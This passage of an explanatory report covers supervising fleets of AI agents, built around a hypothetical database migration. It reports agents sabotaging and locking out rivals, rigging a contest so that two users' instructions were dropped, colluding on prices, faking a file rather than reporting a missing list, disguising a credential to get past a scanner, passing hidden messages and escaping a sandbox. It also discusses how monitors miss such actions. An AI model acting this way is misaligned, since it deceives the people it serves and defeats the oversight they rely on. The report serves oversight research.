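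*MONA* (January 2025), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with shortcuts that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to copy a password now because it will help turn a row green tomorrow. MONA removes that credit. It rewards each action with its immediate reward $r_t$ plus an overseer's rating $A$ of how useful the action looks for the future:

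$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r_t + A(s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

In one experiment, a model wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA did not. In another, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, but with MONA it pushed in one. However, an agent trained with MONA won't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer cannot see the value of its early steps. MONA also doesn't prevent shortcuts that earn reward within a single step.

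There is also a strong case for checking outcomes. A formal check can be much harder to fool than a person reading a plausible account of the steps. Lean rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, whereas people reviewing agents' traces missed wrong answers because the process had seemed reasonable. The selection calculation also applies to grading steps, if the grader approves weak reasoning that sounds good more often than honest reasoning. In 2025, DeepSeek gave similar reasons for training its R1 model mainly with automatic checks on final answers. It had found that steps were hard to define and to judge as correct or incorrect, and it expected that using a model to score them would lead to gaming.

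Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative about what a model is doing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Monitoring that relies on written reasoning could weaken as models improve, although monitors can still read the commands an agent runs.

Even a reliable judge of single steps would miss some violations. OpenAI describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. After an automatic scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, the model disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could score $C(i_t, s_{t-1}, a_t) = 1$ even though the whole sequence was unacceptable. OpenAI now uses a monitor that checks the whole run so far and can pause it.

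How agents achieve a result matters more when they have access to something valuable. The migration agents can access customer records, passwords and a live database, and even a perfect test of the 200 services would not show how the agents got them to pass.

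## What happens when many agents pursue goals in the same place?

On the weekend of the migration, the company's security team also has agents at work. The security agents' desired state is that no program can copy customer records out of the old database, but the migration agents have to copy those records. Each time a security agent closes one route, a migration agent finds another, and both groups are following their instructions.

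Reconciliation loops can keep such a conflict going indefinitely. If one loop is set to maintain three copies of the invoice service and another is set to maintain five, the first will keep stopping the extra copies that the second starts.

Let $E_1, \ldots, E_m$ be the end-state checks of $m$ people whose agents share a system. All of them can get what they asked for only if

$$E_1(s) = E_2(s) = \cdots = E_m(s) = 1 \quad \text{for some state } s.$$

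The migration and security goals meet this condition, because on Monday all 200 services could be using the new database while nobody can copy from the old one. The two groups clash only because the security agents started too early, so a rule about the order of work would solve the problem. But if one person wants a program written entirely in one language and another person wants it entirely in a second language, no order of work will satisfy both.

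The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) describes conflict, in which agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ; miscoordination, in which agents fail to work together despite sharing a goal; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments produced all three.

### Three languages for one program

Anthropic ran 120 episodes of one experiment with each Claude model it tested. In each episode, three copies of the same model had four hours to convert a Python program on a shared server. One agent had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, and at first none knew about the others.

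Agents of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and disguised their own code, sometimes as a rival's.

Anthropic counted an episode as ending in force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one refused to continue, and in a truce if all three agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended in force or never reached a settlement.

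The 98 percent includes some episodes in which an agent first won by force, then undid the lockout and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner.

In many truces, the agents did what a manager would hope for. They apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, they held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and the other two agents accepted defeat. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the agents had dropped the instructions of two of the three users.

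An end-state check would show those two users that they had not got their program, but not that a colleague had asked for something incompatible. The Rust user's check would pass whether the agent had won a contest or locked everyone else out.

The percentages do not show how often such conflicts occur at work, because Anthropic created this one deliberately and the agents had administrator rights. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) talked with companies for an Australian government report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, and found that few connect their agents on purpose. But agents working for different people can still end up working in the same documents, calendars and code, so an accidental conflict seems more likely than a planned encounter.

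### The same choice, made many times

Agents with the same goal can get in each other's way because they tend to make similar choices. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at once, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

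A duplicate name is easy to fix, but the same habit can disable a shared system. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. It makes sense for a single agent to ask more often, but hardly any work gets done when all of them do it.

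Similar agents also make the size of a failure harder to predict. Suppose each of $n$ agents makes a certain mistake with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. The average number of mistakes is $np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance is

$$np(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

If 200 migration agents each have a 4 percent chance of making a mistake, they make eight mistakes on average. If the agents err independently, the standard deviation is about 2.8, so 20 mistakes would be very unusual. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.25, the standard deviation is almost 20. Most weekends would then have fewer than eight mistakes, and a few would have dozens.

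Correlation also makes second opinions less useful. If three reviewers are each wrong 10 percent of the time and err independently, a majority is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time and the extra reviewers add nothing. Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

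The obvious remedy is to use different models. Fortune (2026) reports that among several simulated societies of AI agents, the one that mixed models had the most disagreement and substantive debate. More debate makes agents more likely to notice errors, but they may still not correct them.

### Agreements at other people's expense

Agents can also coordinate too well. In Anthropic's pricing games, three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. Buyers in such a market choose the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards cost.

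Suppose the product costs sellers 10 and three sellers each charge 16. They share each sale and earn 2 each per round, or 20 over ten rounds. A seller that drops its price to 15 takes the whole sale and earns 5, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, nobody earns anything after that. Each seller therefore does better by keeping its price high if it expects the others to retaliate.

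With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence of it than an explicit agreement, because sellers that undercut one another down to cost would also end up with the same price.

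In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents spend ten rounds selling a product that cost 10. The agents could message one another, but no prompt mentioned cooperation. A run counted as collusive if prices trended upwards or stayed at 15 or more.

| What the prompt added | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rules and the profit goal | 1 of 5 |
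| Advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

Agents can evidently collude without anyone asking them to. Five runs per prompt are too few to show that the persona caused the increase, and they provide little support for the researchers' suggestion that the risk will grow as agents become more capable.

In another experiment, three agents each needed ten hours on one processor, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. Agent A, which was first in line, did this for C, which was last, in four of six trials, and never for B. When the favour was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 hours. No agent had broken a rule, but B could then buy only one of the six hours it needed for its first stage, because it had 180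 dollars left and the remaining hours cost 150 dollars each.

An 80-dollar fee for each favour made the alliance temporary, and fewer trials ended with an agent shut out. In these experiments, warning agents not to collude or behave unfairly often failed when they still benefited from doing so. The conference abstract of *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends building safety into the rules for how agents interact, instead of relying on safeguards for each agent.

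An end-state check can easily miss this kind of failure. If a company tells its pricing agent to raise profits and the agent does so by agreeing on prices with competitors, the result passes the check even though customers pay more.

### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic also gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The games were consistently bad. They did not run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn.

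The swarms did differ in how they worked together. Anthropic found that the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged fell as the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, steeply so with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, those two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. Newer models merged most of theirs.

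A high share of merged work can simply mean that agents avoid each other. Anthropic therefore also measured code sharing. If $w_f$ is the share of file $f$ that an agent wrote, its score is the average share written by others, weighted by its own contribution:

$$\frac{\sum_f w_f\,(1 - w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}.$$

An agent that wrote 80 percent of one file and 20 percent of another scores (0.16 + 0.16)/1 = 0.32, while one that works only on its own files scores 0. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work but scored low because each agent mostly worked on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high share of merged work and relatively high code sharing.

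Keeping agents apart suits the Monday migration, where each agent has its own service. It is less useful for a game, where the map, combat and story have to fit together. The share of changes that get merged is also a poor measure of the result, since the newer models did well on it and still produced bad games.

Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and the third named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* offers a plausible reason: the chief executive had no power to cancel work, control budgets or keep the only valid list of tasks, and no way to refer unclear points to a person.

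The 1,000-agent proof run succeeded with one lead, but it also had a shared task database and a program that rejected invalid proofs. In the game experiment, no program could reject a dull game. Anthropic did not test a chief executive with real authority, so the experiment does not show how much the weak leadership mattered compared with the lack of a good check.

### A search that suits a swarm

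Anthropic had better results when it asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. With Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws, while independent agents on the same model, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21.

The swarm had two advantages that make these totals misleading. It used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. It could also search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code assigned to the independent agents.

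| | Swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws in the core code | About 133 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core code | About 200,000 | About 310,000 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this last measure. The swarm may still have been better at choosing where to look, since its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But the independent agents had no chance to choose, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the swarm's agents talking to one another.

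The swarm found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. Those 12 are a small part of the swarm's total but more than half of the independent agents' total. The independent agents found nine flaws that the swarm missed.

The task suits a swarm because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil other agents' work, whereas in the game, one agent's change could make another's unusable.

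### How a mistake becomes a shared fact

Agents that build on one another's work can also pass on mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file, named as if it were an exported mailing list, instead of reporting that no such list existed.

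Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for four days and each lost more than eight hours, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

A check that looked only for a file with the right name would have passed. Opening the file would have exposed the problem, and so would a label recording who created the file and from what source.

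Agents can also fail to share useful information. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

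In the migration, most agents might report that nobody uses the old database any more, while the payroll agent has information showing that the accountants still do. If the agents vote on whether to delete it, they may well choose to. Huang and colleagues found a similar tendency to side with the majority, even when the agent moderating the discussion had initially disagreed with it.

Telling agents to listen more to a lone dissenter would help here, but it could also make them easier to deceive. In a separate test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62 percent for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85 percent for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so better models may be better at weighing evidence, rather than just more or less trusting.

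### Incidents outside the experiments

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three cases in which groups of agents did serious harm or tried to.

One example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. The agents were supposed to work independently, but they left messages for one another in a hidden place inside OpenAI's systems. Some used methods that others had posted, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were. OpenAI once cleared the messages without realizing what they were, and the agents later began exchanging messages again.

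OpenAI believes that training agents to work as helpers under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, the training that makes a fleet easier to direct can also make it easier for agents to draw one another into bad behaviour. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the exchange may have encouraged this behaviour more than it caused it.

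The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 put pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

In the third case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people directed the attack. A hacking group had Claude split a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless and hand them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from the individual tasks.

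Anderson concludes that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. These incidents only partly support that conclusion, because some of the agents were already misbehaving individually and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests. The spying campaign is the clearest example, since each helper could do a task that was acceptable on its own and still contribute to the spying.

### Where each failure would show

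The evidence of a fleet's failure may lie in the result, in one agent's record or only in several records read together.

| Failure | Check on the result | One agent's record | View of the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three languages for one program | Fails for two users and passes for one | Shows the sabotage | Shows incompatible instructions before work starts |
| Flooded job queue | Shows unfinished jobs | Shows one agent's frequent requests | Shows the total load |
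| Collusion on prices | Passes if the goal is profit | May show only an agent matching a public price | Shows all the prices staying above cost |
| Invented contact list | Passes if it looks only for a file | Shows the invention or the empty file, but not both | Shows that the file has no real source |
| Attack split into small tasks | Passes for each task | Shows a harmless-looking task | Shows what the tasks add up to |

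Let $\tau_i$ be the part of the run $\tau$ that agent $i$ carried out. A monitor $M$ that reads each agent's record separately can approve all of them while a check $F$ on the combined run fails:

$$M(\tau_1) = \cdots = M(\tau_n) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad F(\tau) = 0.$$

Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that such monitors fail against attacks split among several agents. Reading each record more carefully does not help if the missing information is in another agent's record.

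Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may be unable to say which agent caused a failure. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but make the decisive step hard to find. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs help in the first two cases. In the third, investigators can attribute the harm only to the agents together, so a company has to decide beforehand which person answers for the whole system.

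They also recommend testing the whole fleet in a realistic setting, because agents that pass their tests individually may still fail together. Such testing requires many runs, because the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of agents. Testers also have to repeat each run, since the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

A company can collect all its agents' records and compare their instructions, as the migration engineer could compare the migration agent's instructions with those of the security team's agent. When agents belong to competing companies, as they might in a real version of the pricing game, no company can see the others' records. An outside authority could still compare the public prices with the sellers' costs.

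## When is it better to watch results, agents or both?

Managers had to choose between watching work and checking results long before AI agents existed. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) compares two departments of a parts distribution company. The purchasing department had 22 employees, who bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse, which stored the items and filled orders, had about 1,400 employees, 150 of them managers.

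Ouchi explains that purchasing had an easy measure of success. Buyers asked several manufacturers for a price and didn't need to know how each one would make the part. Their manager could judge a purchase mainly by its cost. Much of the warehouse work had no such measure, so foremen watched people pick and pack, enforced rules, and checked each worker's output at the end of the day.

According to Ouchi, the right kind of supervision depends on whether a manager can measure results and whether anyone understands how to produce them. The table pairs Ouchi's four examples with parts of the Monday migration.

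| Results measurable? | Process understood? | Ouchi's example | In the migration | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Apollo Moon program | Copying customer records and deleting the old ones | Either |
| Yes | No | Buyers for a fashion boutique | Making a failing search query work on the new database | Results |
| No | Yes | A tin-can factory | Using only passwords the agent has permission to use | Behaviour |
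| No | No | A research laboratory | Choosing a data layout that will suit the company in ten years | Neither |

Nobody can write rules that make a fashion buyer successful, but a boutique can measure sales and markdowns. The manager of a tin-can factory can check that each step is done correctly and know the cans are good without inspecting them. A laboratory can't rely on measuring results or checking steps, so it selects people whose long training has given them the right skills and values. The closest equivalent for the engineer is to choose a model with good judgement and have an expert review its design.

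The Apollo case is the most relevant to agents. NASA had hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step, even though it could have judged the program by whether the spacecraft returned, because a single failure would have been too serious. Customer records need similar monitoring because a count on Monday would show that some are missing but wouldn't restore them.

Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behaviour and measuring output were not substitutes for each other. Even with better tests, then, the engineer will probably still need to watch how the agents work.

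### When does watching behaviour add anything?

Economists have a more exact answer. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who can't see what a worker does. The worker takes an action $a$, and the result $x$ depends partly on that action and partly on luck. The employer may also see a signal $y$, such as a supervisor's impression. Let $f(x,y;a)$ be the probability of seeing $x$ and $y$ together when the worker takes action $a$. The signal is useless if

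$$f(x,y;a) = g(x,y)\,h(x,a)$$

for some functions $g$ and $h$. In words, once the employer knows the result, the signal has nothing more to reveal about the action. Holmstrom proved that in every other case, however noisy the signal, a contract that uses it can leave both sides better off.

One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. If the employer can tell whether the repairman was responsible for maintaining the part that failed, the employer should pay him more when he was not.

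Suppose that 10 percent of the migration agents are careless about rules, and that careful and careless agents are equally likely to turn their row green. A green row then leaves the chance that an agent was careless at 10 percent. But suppose an administrator's login appears in 20 percent of the careless agents' logs and 1 percent of the careful agents' logs. If the engineer finds such a login, the chance becomes

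$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 69\%.$$

A status message that appears automatically whenever the tests pass would add nothing, because it only repeats the result.

Holmstrom's theorem is about pay for workers who dislike effort and risk. Companies don't pay their AI agents, so only the reasoning about evidence carries over. The theorem doesn't account for the cost of obtaining a signal or show how much the signal is worth. Economists have since found exceptions, such as when workers can manipulate every measure that determines their pay. An agent that can edit its own log would be in that position.

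Holmstrom suggests saving money by collecting the signal only after a bad result, or only at random. Checking after bad results suits workers whose neglect makes failure more likely, but it suits agents less well because a forbidden shortcut can make success more likely. So the engineer should also look at surprising successes, such as an agent passing a test on which many others got stuck.

Random checks don't have this blind spot, but they can miss rare problems. If 10 of the 200 agents used a forbidden password and the engineer reads 20 randomly chosen runs in full, the chance of finding at least one of those 10 agents is about 66 percent. If only one agent did it, the chance is 10 percent. Holmstrom notes that even very rare checks can keep workers honest if the signal is precise and the penalty is high enough. That deterrent has no obvious equivalent for agents unless a developer uses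 the findings in training.

### Should a fleet be smaller when its results are hard to measure?

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) extends this kind of theory to a designer who chooses a team's size and its members' rewards but sees only a noisy measure of what the team achieved. The noise has variance $G(n)\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $G$ grows faster than $n$, so large teams are disproportionately hard to assess.

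Ray shows that the best team size falls when the noise $\sigma^2$ rises. For $G(n) = An^2$, the best team size and the best reward for each unit of measured output are

$$\hat{n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A\,r\,c\,\sigma^2}}, \qquad \hat{b} = \frac{q}{2},$$

where $r$ is how much the agents dislike risk, $c$ is how costly effort is to them, and $q$ is what a unit of output is worth. If the noise variance quadruples, a team of 40 should shrink to 20, while the reward stays the same.

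The paper's summary presents constant rewards as a general result, but Ray proves this only when $G$ is a power of $n$ multiplied by a constant. With other functions, noise still weakens rewards, though by less than if the team size were fixed. The model also assumes that agents are identical and dislike variable payoffs. Ray justifies the dislike by saying that an agent with very low earnings could run out of budget and power down. No current fleet works quite like this, and the paper has no experiments.

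The advice about team size is still sensible for another reason. The engineer can't change the number of services, but can run 20 agents at a time until it is clear that the tests catch mistakes.

Ray also adds a supervisor agent. If the supervisor does an amount $m$ of monitoring, the variance falls to $G(n)\sigma^2/m$. But the designer can't see how much the supervisor monitors, so the supervisor needs its own incentive.

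### Putting rules into the goal

The engineer can make watching easier by stating which behaviour matters. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001), from the research institute SRI International, proposes a language for doing this. It describes a prototype in which software agents controlled simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane in Central America. A human supervisor assigned tasks and could add several kinds of rule.

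| Kind of rule | After the hurricane | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Ask before abandoning a high-priority survey | Ask before deleting data |
| Consultation | Let the supervisor choose sites for bases | Let the engineer decide when two teams claim a service |
| Strategy | Keep two helicopters free for evacuations | Try to repair a query before changing the data layout |
| Limit on the whole group | Keep two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters | Keep the total load on the old database below 80 percent |

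The supervisor could also change how often the agents report and in how much detail, for example by asking for full reports at the start and summaries later.

With such rules, the engineer accepts a run only if the final state is right, the invariants held throughout, and every action was allowed:

$$E(s_T) = 1, \qquad I(s_t) = 1 \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad a_t \in P(i_t, s_{t-1}) \;\text{ for every } t,$$

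where $P(i,s)$ is the set of actions that agent $i$ may take in state $s$, including any that a person has approved. Each condition needs its own machinery. A program can test an invariant by repeatedly measuring the system, but it has to test a permission before the action runs. A group limit requires information about the whole fleet, since a truck can't tell whether it may leave headquarters without knowing where the other trucks are. Myers and Morley's prototype covered rules for individual agents and reporting, but not yet limits on the group.

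A rule is stronger if the agent cannot break it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that if credentials never enter an agent's sandbox (its isolated environment), no user, attacker or inventive model can steal them from there. If the engineer had kept the administrator's password out of the search agent's reach, the agent could not have used it, however it interpreted its instructions.

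Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* recommends giving each agent access only to what its task requires, which security specialists call the principle of least privilege. This can be hard to apply to employees, who move between many tasks in a week, but a company can create a new agent for every task. Myers and Morley started from the opposite default, allowing anything that no rule restricted. That is convenient for harmless work, but the engineer has to think of every danger in advance.

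### Asking questions before the work starts

Another way to find missing rules is to have software ask about them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. A user might type only that they want a recipe-sharing platform.

The system divides the request into a tree of topics, from the main functions to the appearance of the pages. At each end point of the tree, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The system summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. When no topics remain, it writes the specification.

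Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases based on real websites. Each case had a detailed specification of what the user really wanted, and a language model given this specification played the user. Another model then counted how many of the hidden requirements appeared in the finished document.

| Model that wrote the specification | Coding agent, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
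|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 percent | 50.3 percent | 67.0 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 percent | 56.5 percent | 61.8 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 percent | 35.9 percent | 55.4 percent |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of 54 percent, compares the tree with ordinary conversation for Gemini. But ordinary conversation did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, the tree's improvement was 19 percent for Gemini and under 4 percent for Claude. Asking questions doesn't help by itself, and the results suggest that how the system organises them matters a good deal.

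The better specifications also led to better websites. In a model's evaluation, sites built with the tree's specifications met 65.6 percent of the requirements, compared with 33.8 percent for sites built without the tree. Human judges also preferred the sites built with it. The models used are now old, and a simulated user with a complete specification may answer more consistently than a person who is still deciding what they want.

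Even the best specification missed a third of the requirements. For the migration, a tree of questions might well include whether agents may delete backups, which the engineer can answer in seconds. But it would not uncover a danger that neither the engineer nor the system had thought of.

### Turning instructions into rules that a program can check

Once the engineer has a list of rules, a person or program has to check 200 runs against it. Developers often give this job to a language model, but a model weighing many conditions at once may overlook one. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the job between a language model and a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

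FormalJudge first uses a language model to break the instructions into small factual questions about the run. Ordinary code extracts prices, dates and other structured data, and a model answers the remaining questions. FormalJudge then writes the rules in Dafny, a programming language for proving that software meets its specification, and a solver checks whether the facts satisfy every rule. The solver's input doesn't include the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't produce a favourable verdict at this step.

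In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most 800 dollars and adds that if they fly, the hotel booking must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a 450-dollar flight that arrives on 16 March and a 300-dollar hotel from 15 March. The 750-dollar total is within the budget, but the hotel booking starts a day early, so the solver rejects the run.

The same example contains a translation error. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formal rule only prohibits an earlier start. A booking from 17 March would leave the traveller without a room for a night and still pass. The solver's proof covers only the formal rule, which a language model wrote.

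Zhou, Sheng and colleagues tested FormalJudge on runs by seven agent models, covering unsafe behaviour, everyday tasks with many constraints, and false reports. On average, it performed 16.6 percent better than a language model judging the runs. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) detected deception by agents ten times its size with more than 90 percent accuracy. In another test, agents revised their work using feedback from the solver, and their accuracy rose from 70.7 to 99.8 percent over three rounds.

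Three frontier models decided by majority vote which verdicts counted as correct. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. The scores therefore measure agreement with the panel, and where the panel shared a mistake, a correct verdict would have been marked wrong.

FormalJudge is most useful for rules about recorded facts. For the migration, it could check that each deletion came after a successful comparison of the old and new records. It would be less useful for a rule like "leave the code easy to maintain", because most of the difficulty is in judging whether the code meets the rule.

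### Keeping mistakes reversible

An engineer needs to watch less closely for mistakes that are easier to undo. Understanding AI describes how software companies already work this way. They record every change so that they can reverse it. They also test each change automatically, have a developer review it, and may release it to 1 percent of users first. An agent in a sandbox needs little supervision while it works, because the company can delete the sandbox and start again if the result is poor.

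A simple calculation shows which actions deserve a person's approval. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $d$ the chance that the reviewer notices, $L$ the loss if the action goes ahead, and $r$ the cost of the review. Reviewing the action pays if

$$p\,d\,L > r.$$

Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and two minutes of the reviewer's time cost 4 dollars. If a wrong deletion costs 100,000 dollars, each review saves an average of 50 dollars and is well worth doing. If the engineer keeps a copy and can restore the records for 200 dollars, each review saves an average of only 10 cents.

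In the migration, agents could work on copies of the data, switch over two services before the other 198, and leave the old database intact for a month. The engineer would then approve only actions such as the final deletion, messages to customers and payments. Having few requests to read should also reduce approval fatigue. Forkast reports that sandboxing alone cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent.

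Understanding AI concludes from such practices that the methods companies use to supervise people should mostly work for agents too. A reader objected that a sandbox works only until an agent is capable enough to break out of it, and that human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to accept a bad plan. OpenAI's test agents have since broken out of their sandbox. A sandbox still limits the damage from ordinary mistakes, but a company that relies on one also needs a way to notice when it fails.

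### Checking every action automatically

The 1,000-agent proof run described by Martin and four colleagues combined isolation with two kinds of automated review. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no internet access and could connect only to an outside gateway, which passed on requests to the model, the shared code and the shared database. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, checked each command and file edit before it ran. An offline monitor also reviewed each of the team's actions.

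The classifier can stop a harmful command, but it has to decide quickly or the agents will spend much of their time waiting. An offline monitor can take longer and consider what happened before and after an action, but by then the action has already run. The sandbox limits the damage if both miss a harmful action.

Whether a person can follow up on the alerts depends on the false alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 agents take 500 actions each, which gives the monitor 500,000 actions to review. Suppose also that 100 of these actions are harmful, the monitor catches 83 of them, and a person needs two minutes for each alert.

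| False alarm rate | False alarms | Time spent on them | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5,000 | 167 hours | 1.6 percent |
| 0.4 percent | 2,000 | 67 hours | 4 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 50 | 100 minutes | 62 percent |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, one person would need more than four working weeks to deal with the alerts from a run that took little more than a day. More than 98 percent of those alerts would be false, which can lead to approval fatigue. At 0.01 percent, one person could deal with the alerts in a morning. For the migration's 20,000 actions, rates of 1, 0.4 and 0.01 percent would produce 200, 80 and 2 false alarms.

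The middle row uses a real figure from mbgsec (2026), a security blog that reproduces Anthropic's results for the classifier that can replace permission prompts in Claude Code. The classifier's first stage is a fast filter, which passes suspicious actions to a second stage for closer examination.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
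| Real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions missed | 6.6 percent | 17 percent |
| Artificial attempts to steal data missed | 1.8 percent | 5.7 percent |

The closer examination removed about 95 percent of the false alarms but let through more than twice as many harmful actions. A monitor with a lower false alarm rate will usually miss more, so the table of alerts makes monitoring look slightly better than it is. The 17 percent also comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 percent.

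mbgsec thinks that Anthropic was right to put few false alarms first, but adds that the classifier gives security teams no new guarantees. It approves of one feature in particular: the classifier doesn't read the agent's messages, in which the agent might argue that a user had already approved the action.

A company can also reduce alerts by judging whole runs instead of single actions. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, this flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. They were looking for people misusing Claude, so these catch rates may not apply to a fleet of agents. But judging runs instead of actions changes the workload in any setting.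 A 1 percent false alarm rate produces 10 false alarms across 1,000 runs, compared with 5,000 across 500,000 actions. If each flagged run takes half an hour to read, the total is 5 hours instead of 167. However, the alerts come only after the agents have finished.

### Who checks the checkers?

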